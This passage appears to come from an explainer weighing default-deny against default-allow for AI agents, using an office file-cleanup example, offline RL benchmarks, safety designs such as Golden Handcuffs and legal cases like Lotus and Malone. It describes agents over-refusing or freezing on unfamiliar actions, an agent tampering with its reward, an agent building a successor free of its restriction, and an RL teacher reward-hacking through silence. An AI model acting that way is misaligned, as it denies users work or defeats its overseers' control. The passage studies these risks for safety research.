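In the office example, this suggests that default-deny can protect against a badly chosen goal as well as poor estimates. Suppose the company rewards its agent for every gigabyte it frees. An agent that may do only what careful staff have done before will leave the .lgx files alone, even though deleting them would earn it a reward. But if the staff delete whatever they don't recognise, a pessimistic agent will learn to do the same. Li and colleagues warn that when the record is biased against what the user wants, even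 the right reward may not lead to the right behaviour.

### Whether pessimism goes too far

A pessimistic learner avoids actions that its data barely covers, "even if the true value in those regions might be high", as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback with a game of two levers and 100 pulls. One lever pays out half the time, and the data contains no pulls of the other. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent only ever pulls the first lever. If the second pays out nine times in ten, the agent earns about 50 when it could have earned nearly 90.

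Their alternative is an agent that averages over all the environments that fit the record, weighted by plausibility, whereas a pessimist plans for one of the worst. It also remembers what has happened since it started work. In the game, it tries the second lever a few times and then settles on whichever lever seems better. When the second lever is worse, the agent earns slightly less than the pessimist.

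Ni and colleagues turned this into a full algorithm, NEUBAY, and tested it on 33 datasets from two public benchmarks, D4RL and NeoRL. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
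| D4RL, robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL, ant in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

In all four groups of hand and ant datasets, NEUBAY had a lower average score than the best pessimistic method that learns a simulator. It still set a new best score on seven individual datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets that recorded poor behaviour, but on only three of the 15 that recorded decent behaviour and covered few alternatives.

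The same researchers then added a penalty for uncertainty to NEUBAY and varied its strength. On the 12 D4RL datasets of walking and running robots, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a small one, 73.1 with one five times as large and 57.4 with one 25 times as large. Ni and colleagues therefore have good evidence against heavy pessimism but little against a mild form. The effect also varied widely between datasets, and on one hopper dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

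NEUBAY also uses a novelty detector. It ends a simulated run when its 100 simulators disagree more than they do anywhere in the record, but it doesn't penalize the disagreement. When Ni and colleagues made it end the runs much sooner, the average on those 12 datasets fell to 22.5 because the learner was again relying on overestimated values. An agent that gives up pessimism needs some other protection against overestimation.

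Newer pessimistic methods score higher than the ones that made pessimism popular. In 2020, Kidambi and colleagues reported average scores of 64.4 for MOReL and 54.9 for CQL on D4RL's walking and running tasks. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, CQL averages 61.6 and five newer pessimistic methods average 80 or more. CQL's average differs between the two comparisons, so their scores aren't exactly comparable, but the newer methods' lead is far larger than that difference. CQL is an early version of pessimism, so its results aren't a good reason to reject the whole approach.

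Much recent work tries to apply pessimism more selectively. *UNIQ* (2026) adjusts the level of pessimism in each state according to how much an ensemble of estimators disagrees. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn from several consecutive steps of the record at a time, which keeps estimates closer to what happened and reduces excessive pessimism. They report that their method does at least as well as the policy that produced the record and that it consistently beats single-step methods on the D4RL benchmark.

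In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it is applied equally to equivalent situations. They trained networks to control a robot arm whose shoulder sat at one of four points on a circle, then tested them with the shoulder elsewhere on the circle. When they lowered the estimated values in the same way at all four points, the arm could still do nearly as well as possible in new positions, even when the estimates were too low by ten times the largest possible return. When they lowered the values unevenly, performance in new positions got worse as pessimism increased.

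In the office logs, staff might archive old reports from the sales folder but never from the legal folder. A penalty based on familiarity alone would stop the agent from archiving legal reports, which is a mistake if the two folders are equivalent but may be wise if they aren't. Weltevrede and colleagues knew that turning the arm makes no difference to the task, but people may not yet know which familiar cases an unprecedented situation resembles.

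Defenders of pessimism can also reply that the record limits what any method can learn from it. Kidambi and colleagues prove that when the record misses part of what the best policy would do, every method that learns only from that record can suffer a loss, whether or not it is pessimistic. The agent in the lever game avoids this limit by collecting new data as it plays. Such experiments do little harm when a bad pull wastes one turn in a hundred, or when a robot that falls over in a simulator can start again. They can do much more harm when an agent deletes a file to find out whether anyone needs it.

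An agent that gives up pessimism may still refuse unprecedented actions. Suppose it has no idea how risky it is to delete .lgx files, so it treats every chance of harm from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Its average estimate is 50%, far above the 1% threshold, so it leaves the files alone, as a pessimist would. After 99 harmless deletions of comparable files, its estimate drops below 1% and it starts deleting, while the pessimist waits for 299. To delete the first file without that experience, the agent would need some reason to think that odd files are usually junk.

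## The case for default-deny from agents designed to respect precedent

A gate stops only the actions that pass through it, and an offline learner's caution depends on the record it learned from. Some AI safety researchers have therefore tried to design an agent whose own planning makes it reluctant to be the first to do anything, including harmful things that nobody thought to forbid. Their case rests mainly on proofs about idealised agents that no computer could fully run.

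### Narrow concepts and vetoes

No default helps if the agent mistakes the .lgx files for temporary files. Eliezer Yudkowsky's remedy is to teach the agent narrower concepts. A conservative concept is a fairly simple rule that covers the known examples and as little else as possible. *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates this with numbers. Suppose someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a concept they have in mind, and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits, but it allows infinitely many other numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" includes only nine numbers, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" includes seven. A list of the four confirmed numbers is the narrowest option, but it isn't a simple rule and would never cover a new case.

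Suppose a future AI system has seen five burritos and five other things, and someone asks it for a burrito. If none of the other things contained poison, the simplest rule that separates the two groups may allow a poisoned burrito. The system's trainers could add an example containing botulinum toxin, but the system might still not learn to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. A narrow concept of a burrito should exclude all three without anyone listing them, because none of the five burritos was poisonous. The concept must still be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that isn't a molecular copy of the others.

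Arbital extends the idea to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than use nanotechnology. It could also flag any unusual step for the user to check. But a powerful optimiser may find a harmful option that still counts as conservative.

Byrnes (2020), in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*, proposes that one bad part should be enough to reject a whole plan. The proposal assumes a brain-like agent that stores a separate reward prediction for each familiar piece of a plan, so it can evaluate those pieces even in a new combination. Suppose it predicts +8 for "free up disk space", +3 for "remove files nobody opens" and −6 for "destroy something for good". An agent that averages these gets +1.7 and deletes the .lgx files, while one that takes the lowest gets −6 and rejects the plan. If the agent rejects every plan, it does nothing.

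A veto protects against new combinations of familiar pieces only if the agent already objects to one of the pieces. Someone also has to decide how strong an objection must be to trigger a veto. If every slight objection does, the agent can't do anything. Byrnes agreed with a reader that freezing whenever all the options look bad would eventually be a poor strategy.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

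*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines this kind of caution mathematically. Its agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe, and what reward between 0 and 1 it will receive, after any series of actions. The agent updates each model's probability as evidence comes in. It then takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. The pessimistic value of a policy is its lowest value in any of those models, and the agent prefers the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

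For the .lgx files, the two leading models might look like this.

| World-model | Weight | Value of deleting | Value of leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files are junk | 90% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The files are the only record of something | 6% | 0 | 0.7 |

Many stranger models share the remaining 4%. With β = 0.85, the agent considers only the top row and deletes the files. With β = 0.95, it considers both rows and deletion has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent leaves the files alone. An agent that averaged over all the models would delete the files, whatever the stranger models predicted.

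The agent also has a mentor. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the best pessimistic value is 0, which means every policy might end in disaster.

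Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event E. The proof uses a doomsday model, which matches the true world until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent's observations before E are equally likely under this model and the true one, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. If β is high enough to include the doomsday model, any action that causes E has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

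The chance that the agent ever causes E first is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the starting weight of the true world and c is the doomsday model's starting weight divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, keeping that chance below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. An agent that takes so many models seriously may find a possible disaster in almost everything and keep handing over for a very long time. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because it raises the weight of the true world before the agent starts.

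The designers need only a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the catastrophe they fear, not a definition of it. But the theorem defines an event as a feature of the agent's own record of actions and observations. If the record shows that the payroll program reads a certain file, the theorem can cover "deleting a file that payroll reads". Otherwise, the payroll accident described earlier can still happen.

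An agent that respects precedent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter prove more generally that the agent's performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's, while its chance of handing over to the mentor approaches zero.

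The coin example also shows a weakness in the theorem, which restricts only who completes an event. An agent can bring an event close, and the mentor can then complete it without meaning to. In the example, an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all.

Cohen and Hutter also argue, informally, that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the agent's experience fits two models. In one, its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and in the other, on the number someone types at a keyboard. An ordinary agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent expects little reward from doing so, because the first model might be right and the operators wouldn't be satisfied.

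### Golden Handcuffs

Cohen and Hutter's results cover how their agent eventually performs, but not how long it takes to reach that performance. The results for Golden Handcuffs, a design from April 2026, include a rate.

Real rewards again lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is a large number. It never receives a negative reward. After a run of high rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. Instead of planning for the worst model, it averages over all computable world-models, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. It has one or more mentors and follows these rules:

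- At step t, with probability 1/∛t, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for a while so that the agent can learn from it.
- If the best average reward the agent can expect is −1 or lower, a mentor takes over.
- Otherwise, the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

If the agent assigns probability q to a disaster in which every reward from now on is −L, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. A mentor is therefore certain to take over once q reaches 2 / (L + 1), which is 20% when L = 9 and 0.2% when L = 999.

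Novelty raises q because of how the agent weighs world-models. For example, a program might read the agent's history from the beginning and halt the first time the agent deletes an .lgx file. For every such program, there is a world-model in which events proceed as usual until the program halts, after which every reward is −L. The shorter the program, the more weight the agent gives this model.

The stopping complexity of a moment is the length in bits of the shortest program that halts exactly then. The first occurrence of something simple has a low stopping complexity. The 5,317th deletion of a temporary file usually has a higher one, because the program has to contain the number 5,317. Some moments also have a low stopping complexity for irrelevant reasons. For example, a program that halts at step one million is short, so with a large enough L the agent would hand over at that step even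 if nothing unusual was happening.

The safety result follows from these weights. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E in the agent's history, and C is a constant that is the same for every event. Each extra bit needed to describe E doubles the L required, so an event that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times as large.

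Precedent builds up as E recurs. For the agent to cause the nth occurrence of E, n has to satisfy

n × (log₂(n + 1))² > L / 2^(K(E) + C).

If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors have to cause E at least 36 times before the agent can. After that, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing E.

Description length also answers the objection that everything is unprecedented under some description. For example, nobody has ever deleted this particular .lgx file on a Tuesday after archiving eleven reports. If the agent stopped for every such description, it could never act. In Golden Handcuffs, long descriptions have too little weight to trigger a handover, and L determines how long a description must be for this to apply. β has a similar role in Cohen and Hutter's design.

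The designers also prove a limit on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of its best mentor. For any small ε, the limit applies to steps at which some mentor could expect to do better than the agent by at least ε. The expected number of these among the first T steps grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so their share falls towards zero as T increases. As a rough guide, T^(2/3) is 1% of T when T is a million and 0.1% when T is a billion.

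The agent can still rely on mentors for a very long time. The length of a mentor's turn depends on the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, a turn that begins around the billionth step lasts about 345 steps, and the next one starts after the agent has worked on its own for about 1,000 steps. At that point, mentors make about a quarter of the decisions, not counting handovers for safety. By the trillionth step, their share is about 4%.

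The expected number of steps that the agent hands over for safety is at most

(L / (1 − γ)) × ln(1/w),

where w is again the starting weight of the true world. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.1%, that comes to about 690,000. The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, but it grows in proportion to L, so protection against more complicated events may require many more handovers.

### Limits of Golden Handcuffs

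No computer can run the agent exactly, because its beliefs cover every computable world and no general method can determine which programs halt. There is no general way to calculate K(E) either, so a designer couldn't confirm that L was large enough for a particular catastrophe.

The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad. The designers acknowledge that it may never achieve outcomes that require more skill than any mentor has. An office agent that devised a much better filing system would keep using the old one if the new system was simple to describe and no mentor had tried it.

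The guarantee assumes that mentors never complete a harmful event. This assumption is hard to meet, because a mentor takes over in whatever situation the agent and the other mentors have left. Mentors also set precedents by mistake. If a tired manager keeps deleting unfamiliar files, the agent may eventually be free to do the same.

Finally, the agent might create a successor that lacks the restriction. The safety result covers this too if L is large enough and no mentor has ever created such a successor. But if one starts running, a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop it.

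### Why predicting a trusted person isn't enough

A more practical approach is to train a model to predict what a trusted person would do, then penalise the agent for straying from the model's predictions. Developers commonly use such a penalty when training language models with reinforcement learning. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it may fail in unprecedented situations.

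A careful predictor that has never seen the trusted person in some new situation can't rule out much about what they would do there, and it is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. A reward-seeking agent can therefore wait for a new situation, switch to a simple plan that no human would follow, and incur only a small penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that extra data helps very little, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

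They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a chat and received a higher reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. A fixed limit applied to how far the whole conversation could stray from Mixtral's predictions. Under the looser of two limits, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. Switching to silence used up much of the limit, but after that Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it added almost nothing to the total.

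The smaller budget allows behaviour with a predicted chance of roughly 1 in 22,000, and the agent still used most of it on empty replies. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps giving empty replies in even one in 22,000 real conversations. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral above the agent in 84.7% of pairs with the smaller budget and 88.7% with the larger one. Silence is a mild failure, and the researchers say both Mixtral and the training were too weak to test their full theory.

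Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. Suppose one plausible model of the manager gives a 30% chance of deleting the .lgx files and a 70% chance of leaving them, and another gives 0% for deleting, 60% for leaving and 40% for archiving. The imitator takes the lowest figure for each action, so it leaves the files with probability 60%, asks for help with probability 40%, and never deletes or archives them. If the manager would never delete the files, and the true model of the manager is among the plausible ones, the imitator won't delete them either. The same guarantee holds for an agent that has to stay close to this imitator. But Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the imitator.

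### Approximations and experiments

The theorems show that designers could, in principle, get an agent to avoid catastrophes they can't define, without making it less capable than its mentor. The theorems assume that the agent's beliefs cover every relevant possibility, so they don't show that any existing agent does this. Golden Handcuffs reports no experiments, and says they are needed to find out whether L can be set to a level that suits real tasks.

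In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen sketches a version that engineers could train. An adversary network learns a world-model that makes the agent's rewards as low as possible while still fitting the agent's experience almost as well as the best model does. The agent then trains inside this world-model, so it can try new actions there before trying them in reality. If the adversary can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent can't act at all. Cohen calls this "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one" and suggests limiting the pessimism to chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying.

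The software project *pessimistic agents* approximates Cohen and Hutter's design. It replaces the world-models with a range of estimates for each action's value and uses a low one. Its developers report a working demonstration in small environments whose states fit in a table, but list the neural-network version as unfinished.

Researchers have also applied pessimism to the reward models that score language models' answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for a cautious score:

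cautious score = −b × ln(average of e^(−r/b)).

Here r ranges over the plausible rewards for an answer, and b sets the degree of caution. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0. With b = 10, the score is 0.39, close to the average of 0.4. With b = 0.1, it is 0.07, close to the worst case of 0. So, at least for a single score, raising b moves the method from planning for the worst case at one extreme to averaging at the other.

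Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a penalty for novelty in *From Curiosity to Caution*. A small language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the reward model's picks eventually got worse, because it increasingly chose odd answers that it had overrated. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Where that network made large errors, they treated the answer as unfamiliar and lowered its score. The table shows the share of correct picks from 512 answers.

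| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with novelty penalty | Novelty penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues trained the novelty penalty only on GSM8K questions, but it also helped on other kinds of questions. On the two unfamiliar tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. This is good evidence that avoiding unfamiliar options can protect a system from its own scoring errors. But the system always had to choose an answer and had no mentor to consult, so the experiment didn't test refusing to answer or handing over the decision. A wrong answer to a mathematics question also did no damage.

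An agent could use several networks trained on the same data in place of the set of plausible models, much as MOReL uses four networks to decide what is unknown. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. In the proofs, the agent's beliefs always include a model that predicts disaster after a sufficiently simple new event, but a handful of networks may all predict that nothing will go wrong.

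## The case for default-allow

Agents designed to respect precedent treat an action's novelty as a reason to hold back. Most legal systems apply the opposite default to private people, who may do something new as long as no rule forbids it. Defenders of default-allow can apply this principle to AI agents. They can also argue that an agent has to try new things to learn which ones are good, and that courts can deal with harm after it happens.

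### Freedom where there is no rule

The principle is strongest in criminal law. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bars states from convicting anyone for an act that was not a crime under national or international law when it was committed. People can obey only the rules that exist when they act, so a gap in the criminal law favours the accused.

This gives an agent less freedom than it seems to. Article 7 prohibits punishment under a rule made later, but an office that tells its agent "anything we haven't permitted is forbidden" has announced its rule in advance, and using a gate to block a deletion isn't punishment.

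In 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, applied a similar default to states. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, sinking it and killing eight people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law authorised it, while Turkey argued that it could do so as long as no rule prohibited it.

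The Court sided with Turkey. It reasoned that international law comes from the consent of independent states and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". It added that France's rule would often paralyse national courts, because they could seldom cite a universally accepted rule that gave them jurisdiction. The Court also looked for a prohibition in cases, treaties and scholarly writings and found none that applied, so Turkey didn't win on the default alone.

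The same judgment contains the opposite default for acts abroad, where a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The freedom to act without permission therefore covers what a state does within its own territory, and part of the dispute was over what counts as acting there. Judge Loder, who dissented, held that a state's criminal law cannot reach what a foreigner does on foreign territory. Under a similar arrangement in an office, an agent could act freely only in its own scratch folder and would need permission to delete the .lgx files from the shared drive.

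States later reversed the result. Treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 allow only the flag state of the accused's ship or the accused's state of nationality to prosecute over such collisions (Serdy, 2026). Defenders of default-allow can say the system worked properly, since the default settled the case until states had agreed on a rule. But states took 25 years to agree, and collisions between ships are rare. An agent can repeat a harmful action thousands of times before anyone writes a rule against it.

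### A telephone tap that nothing forbade

In 1978, at the trial of James Malone, an English antique dealer charged with handling stolen goods, it emerged that a police officer's notebook contained details of one of Malone's telephone calls. The Post Office had recorded the call for the police under a warrant from the Home Secretary. Malone sued, arguing among other things that the tap was unlawful because no statute or principle of common law gave anyone the power to do it.

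In *Malone v Commissioner of the Police for the Metropolis (No 2)* (1979), Malone lost his challenge to the tapping of his telephone. Sir Robert Megarry ruled that the Post Office had not trespassed, since it made the recording on its own premises, and that English law recognised no general right of privacy. He concluded that tapping needed no authorisation and "can lawfully be done simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful".

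Megarry didn't treat the lack of precedent as decisive. "There has to be a first time for everything," he wrote, and he would have recognised a new right if existing principles and analogies had pointed firmly to one. But he thought only Parliament could write the detailed safeguards that tapping needed, and said the subject "cries out for legislation". In 1980, the government announced it would not legislate, because interception has to be secret to be effective.

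The legal commentator David Allen Green (2023) describes a problem with the principle that people may do anything the law doesn't prohibit. It sounds like a protection for the individual, but when applied to the state, it lets officials treat individuals however they like until a law stops them.

Malone took his case to Strasbourg and won unanimously. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984) that an interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", which requires more than the absence of a domestic prohibition. The law must make reasonably clear when and how officials may use such a power. The judges accepted that Britain had detailed procedures and issued relatively few warrants, but nobody could say with confidence which of the procedures were binding and which the government could change when it liked.

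The Post Office also gave the police records of the numbers that people dialled. The European Court of Human Rights found no legal rules governing this practice "apart from the simple absence of prohibition". It accepted that the practice was lawful under English law but ruled that it breached the Convention. The judges gave particular weight to secrecy, because people who don't know that someone is listening can't object.

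Suppose the office agent reads the staff's private messages to look for duplicates, and no instruction mentions those messages. Megarry's reasoning would allow this if no other law prohibited it. Under the Strasbourg standard, someone would first have to write down when and for what purpose the agent may read messages. The Convention binds states rather than office software, but the staff would have the same complaint as Malone.

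### Whether a gap is already a permission

A closure rule settles in advance every gap in a set of rules. Default-allow and default-deny are both closure rules. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen argued in *Pure Theory of Law* that the law needs no such rule because it has no gaps. If no rule obliges a person to do something or to refrain from it, that person is free to do either. A judge can therefore decide every case by dismissing any claim that no rule supports. In Kelsen's view, people speak of a gap when they dislike this result.

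If Kelsen is right, default-allow applies in an office whether or not anyone chose it. No instruction forbids deleting the .lgx files, so on his view the agent may delete them.

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin replied that this argument runs together two meanings of "permitted". An action is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if some rule expressly permits it. The maxim "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" makes a different claim in each sense:

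- **Weak permission:** if no rule forbids an action, then no rule forbids it. This is always true, but it gives the agent no new information.
- **Strong permission:** if no rule forbids an action, then some rule permits it. This would fill every gap, but it is false of the manager's instructions, which contain no rule about .lgx files at all.

The maxim is therefore either empty or, for many sets of rules, false. The office could make the strong version true by adding a line such as "you may do anything we haven't forbidden", but it could just as easily add the opposite line. Logic gives no reason to prefer either, so defenders of default-allow have to show that their closure rule has better results.

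The difference also matters after the agent has acted. Megarry found only a weak permission for tapping, and the Strasbourg court required something closer to a strong one. Serdy warns against inferring a strong permission from a weak one in international law. The absence of a rule against X is not a positive right to do X, and it doesn't excuse breaking another rule. If the .lgx files turn out to be tax records that the company must keep by law, it can't defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to leave them alone.

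Default-allow permits less when the prohibitions are written broadly. Citizens can tolerate it partly because the law forbids theft, criminal damage and careless injury in general terms, without listing every way to commit them. If the manager had added "never destroy anything you can't restore", and the office had no backups, that rule would protect the .lgx files even under default-allow. But the agent would have to work out what it can restore, which is harder than checking a file type against a list.

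### Optimism about the unknown

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a separate argument for trying things that no rule or record covers. An agent that avoids every unfamiliar action, like the pessimist in the lever game, never finds out that some of them are safe or better than the familiar ones. It also never corrects its caution, because it collects no evidence that could show the caution is mistaken.

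R-MAX, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, builds the opposite attitude into the agent's planning. It works as follows:

- The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It treats a pair of a state and an action as unknown until it has tried that pair m times.
- It assumes that every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that pays the highest possible reward at every step, forever.
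- For known pairs, it uses the rewards and next states that it has observed.
- It works out the best policy on these assumptions and follows it, then plans again whenever a pair becomes known.

MOReL's halt state makes the unknown as bad as possible so that the agent avoids it. R-MAX does almost exactly the reverse so that the agent explores it.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such an agent will, with high probability, come close to the best possible average reward in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions and a few other quantities. Because every unknown pair looks as good as it could be, the agent's estimate for its chosen plan is roughly at least as high as the true value of the best policy. If the plan keeps to known pairs, where the estimates are accurate, the agent earns about that much. Otherwise it tries unknown pairs and learns from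 them, which can happen only a limited number of times. With 50 types of file, three possible actions and m = 5, the agent runs out of unknown pairs after 750 tries.

Suppose the office agent will face 1,000 similar batches of odd files. Leaving a batch alone is worth 0.7. Deleting it is worth either 0.9 or 0.2, and five tries will show which. If deletion is the better choice, the agent gains 0.2 a batch, or 200 in all. If it is the worse one, the agent loses 0.5 on each of five batches, or 2.5, and then stops. Trying is worthwhile if the chance that deletion is better exceeds

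2.5 / (200 + 2.5) ≈ 1.2%.

The argument depends on the agent being able to recover from its mistakes. Suppose instead that, if deletion is the wrong choice, the first one ruins the office's records for good, so that all 1,000 batches are worth nothing. A bad experiment then costs 700 rather than 2.5, and the threshold rises to

700 / (200 + 700) ≈ 78%.

R-MAX would still try the deletion, because it doesn't estimate these chances. It assumes the best about anything it hasn't tried.

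Brafman and Tennenholtz's guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Some later analyses of optimistic agents drop this assumption and compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent that has wiped the shared drive still performs perfectly if it acts optimally afterward.

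An office could supply the missing condition by giving its agent a copy of the drive to practise on. The copy would soon show whether the payroll program still runs without the .lgx files, but not whether an auditor will ask for them in two years. R-MAX counts a state-action pair as known after m tries, which makes sense only if each try's consequences appear promptly. An agent that hears no complaints after five deletions may have deleted files that people look for only once a year.

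The number of experiments also depends on whether agents share their results. If 200 agents keep separate counts and each makes five tries, the company pays for 1,000 experiments to learn one fact, when five would be enough with a shared record.

### Paying for harm afterwards

People who act in a gap in the law can't be punished under criminal laws passed later, but they may still have to pay for the damage they do. Defenders of default-allow can therefore argue for relying on liability rather than prohibiting unprecedented actions in advance. A court judging an accident knows what happened, which rule-writers could only have guessed. People who expect to pay for any harm they cause also have a reason to be careful even where no rule applies.

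A person who must pay for any harm will go ahead only if the probability of harm, p, is below the threshold worked out earlier, B / (B + H), which is 1% for the .lgx files (B = 1, H = 99). A well-informed rule-maker would choose the same threshold, but here no rule-maker has to know p.

The incentive weakens if the person can't pay in full or may never be caught. The table shows what happens to the threshold.

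| Situation | Expected payment if harm occurs | Goes ahead if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|
| Always caught, can pay in full | 99 | 1% |
| Caught one time in four, can pay in full | 24.75 | 3.9% |
| Always caught, can pay only 20 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Caught one time in four, can pay only 20 | 5 | 16.7% |
| Can't pay anything | 0 | 100% |

Malone's case shows that people can challenge an action only if they find out about it. He could sue only because a notebook entry came up at his trial, and the government refused to disclose whether the police had intercepted any of his other calls. Similarly, when an agent deletes files, the office can't be sure what else was deleted unless it keeps a log that the agent can't alter.

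The last row describes the agent itself. It has no money, so the threat of damages can affect its behaviour only through the people who build or deploy it. They have a reason to restrain it if the law makes them pay, but in the United States it is uncertain whether they would have to pay for harm in unprecedented situations. A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the injury was foreseeable, and a developer can answer that nobody could have predicted the particular chain of events that led to it.

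In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that a novel path to harm should not excuse the developer. In one of his examples, an agent that controls a home's appliances turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, sets fire to something nearby and causes serious burns. The resident may lose if the court asks whether anyone could have foreseen that exact sequence, but has a much better chance if it asks whether an autonomous agent might foreseeably injure someone by malfunctioning.

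Abungu prefers the broader question because developers' own choices make agents unpredictable. Developers choose designs that perform well over designs that people can interpret and predict, and they give up direct control so that the agent can work alone. He thinks it would be unfair to let them escape liability by citing that unpredictability. He would have courts accept, as a general category, that agents may cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse.

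The change would apply mainly when a court decides whether the developer owed the injured person a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts to decide whether the developer had been careless and whether that carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. A developer who had taken reasonable care wouldn't have to pay, and the injured person would bear the loss. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't help an office that lost its files.

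Abungu cites Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, who both think it should be enough that the general kind of risk was foreseeable. But he also cites Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, who say it is unclear how courts will decide. Until they do, liability is a weak basis for default-allow. If courts accept novelty as a defence, developers will most easily avoid paying in unprecedented situations, where default-allow relies most on the threat of liability.

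### Whether an agent is more like a citizen or an official

The liberty argument began with people acting for themselves. English judges have often said that public bodies, by contrast, need positive legal authority for what they do. In 1995, in a case about a county council that had banned deer hunting on its land, Mr Justice Laws held that private persons may do anything the law does not prohibit, but that "for public bodies the rule is opposite". New Zealand's chief justice, Sian Elias, took the same view in a 2011 case about police video surveillance, but allowed exceptions, including steps "purely incidental" to powers that officials already have.

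The reversal isn't complete. It is settled for bodies created by statute, which have only the powers the statute gives them. For ministers and the police, Mortimer (2012) defends Megarry's view in a law dissertation, *Is positive authorisation in law necessary for lawful public body action?* Mortimer argues that they should be free to act without authorisation as long as they break no law and infringe nobody's legal rights, partly because government couldn't function effectively otherwise. In 2000, the English Court of Appeal let the health secretary keep a list of people thought unsuitable to work with children, although no statute provided for one, reasoning that a private person could have kept the same list. Parliament can also change the default, as it did in 2011 when it gave English councils a general power to do what individuals may do.

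Even so, there are reasons to treat officials differently from private people. For years, the British Treasury relied on the "Ram doctrine", which held that ministers can do anything a private person can do unless legislation limits them. In *The pre-emption of Parliament* (2013), the House of Lords Constitution Committee called this inaccurate and said that nobody should use the phrase any more. Unlike private people, ministers spend public money and may not use their powers irrationally.

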